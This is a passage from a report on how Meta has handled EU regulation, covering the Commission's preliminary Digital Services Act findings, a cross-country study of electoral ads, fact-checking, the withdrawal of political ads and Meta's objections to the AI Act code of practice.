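Marsh accepted that platforms should be free to share unfinished tools and noted that Meta had compiled hundreds of search terms. But he thought local monitoring groups could have supplied better lists, and a simple keyword filter would have let users remove the irrelevant posts themselves. Releasing the dashboards so late left little time to fix them.

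Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get public data and for users to report illegal content. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed its data-access, reporting and appeal tools to meet the law. Euronews (2025) reported that the parts of the case on deceptive advertising and political content were still open, and the Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations* that it was continuing to investigate.

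Two later sets of findings concerned children under 13 and addictive design, not elections. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the first, and Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design* covers the second. The scam-advertising finding of December 2026 is closer to the deceptive-advertising part of the case, but it concerns fraud. On 6 November 2026, the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* showed no fine or final decision against Meta under the DSA, although the Commission had by then fined X, Temu and AliExpress.

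### The study of political advertising

*A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (Meyer, 2025) is the most detailed outside check on Pancini's promises about advertising. Meyer wrote it for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network. Researchers in 15 countries collected ads that parties elected to the Parliament had run on Meta and Google between 1 April and 5 June 2024. They found 29,989 ads, which cost €8.7 million in total. About 19,000 of these ran on Meta, at a cost of €5.3 million. Meta had removed far more ads, 430,000 in six months, but those came from all kinds of advertisers and included ads on social issues.

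The researchers then took up to three ads per party from each platform and compared the published information with 19 requirements in the EU's new regulation on political advertising. Their results for Meta were:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 9 |
| Partly met | 4 |
| Not met | 3 |
| Not assessed | 3 |

Google fully met seven requirements. The requirements did not apply until October 2025, so failing to meet them during the campaign did not breach the regulation. The three that Meta failed were a way to report a suspicious ad from its Ad Library, a notice when it had suspended an earlier version of an ad, and an explanation of how it used AI to target or deliver ads. Pancini had told readers about AI in the content of ads but had not mentioned its use in deciding who saw them. The researchers examined the ads only in the companies' archives, so they couldn't check whether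 Facebook and Instagram users had seen the promised labels.

Pancini had also said that anyone could look up targeting information in the Ad Library. The researchers could still do so in April and May 2025, but by August that information had disappeared for every country they checked, so they could no longer verify their own results. Meyer concluded that Meta's transparency seemed to be getting worse.

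### What remained in 2026

Meta's fact-checking programme continues in the EU. In January 2025 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write. European fact-checkers feared that the EU would be next. *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU*, by Panizio and Canetta, collects ten false stories that the programme had helped contain. Both work for Facta, one of Meta's partners, so they had an interest in keeping the programme.

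In its report updated in June 2026, Meta still described independent fact-checkers as part of its EU system, but said it regularly reviews its practices in light of changes such as Community Notes. The labels are still disputed. During Italy's 2026 referendum campaign on judicial reform, Meta put a video by the historian Alessandro Barbero behind a "False information" screen and limited its reach, according to a complaint by Five Star Movement members of the European Parliament reported by Eunews.

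Since 6 October 2025 Meta has refused political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU, citing "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in the new regulation. Google also withdrew from political advertising in the EU. The disclaimers and AI disclosures that Pancini described for these ads therefore no longer apply there, and Meta now has to identify political ads to block them. That may be no easier than labelling them, because advertisers trying to evade the ban have no reason to declare their ads as political.

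Meta still acts against covert networks, and removed one that targeted European countries in the second half of 2025. It has extended AI labels to video ads that advertisers create or significantly edit with Meta's generative tools. The label appears beside the word "Sponsored" or inside a menu, where few people are likely to look. The operations centre was specific to the 2024 vote, but Meta reported election work for Norway, the Czech Republic, Ireland and the Netherlands in late 2025.

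### The AI Act

Other people have made Meta's case on the AI Act. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the General-purpose AI Code of Practice. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act, and that this overreach would hold back the development and use of advanced models in Europe. He also pointed out that more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the law.

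The Commission argues that the code turns the Act's general duties into steps that developers can follow on documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, serious risks, and that it gives companies that sign more legal certainty and less paperwork. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove it in some other way, and they can expect more questions from the AI Office.

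Kaplan's objection is strongest if the Commission comes to judge every company by the code, because even those that hadn't signed would then have to follow it. But he didn't say which measures went beyond the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it.

Reinisch, Meta's European policy chief, argued more broadly in his Brussels speech of 24 March 2026 that advanced AI was becoming a race between the United States and China, and that even a distant third place was not certain for Europe. He saw irrelevance as a greater danger than dependence on foreign technology. He supported simplifying EU rules but called the current efforts underwhelming, partly because the people reforming the rules were often the ones who had just written them. He did not name the AI Act, and his one specific example, replaceable batteries, comes from a different law.

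Meta has been more conciliatory in Italy. In July 2026 it gave the Chamber of Deputies a written submission, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act* (2026), on a decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act. Meta raised problems with the decree and recommended changes, but said it fully shared the aim of effective and proportionate penalties.
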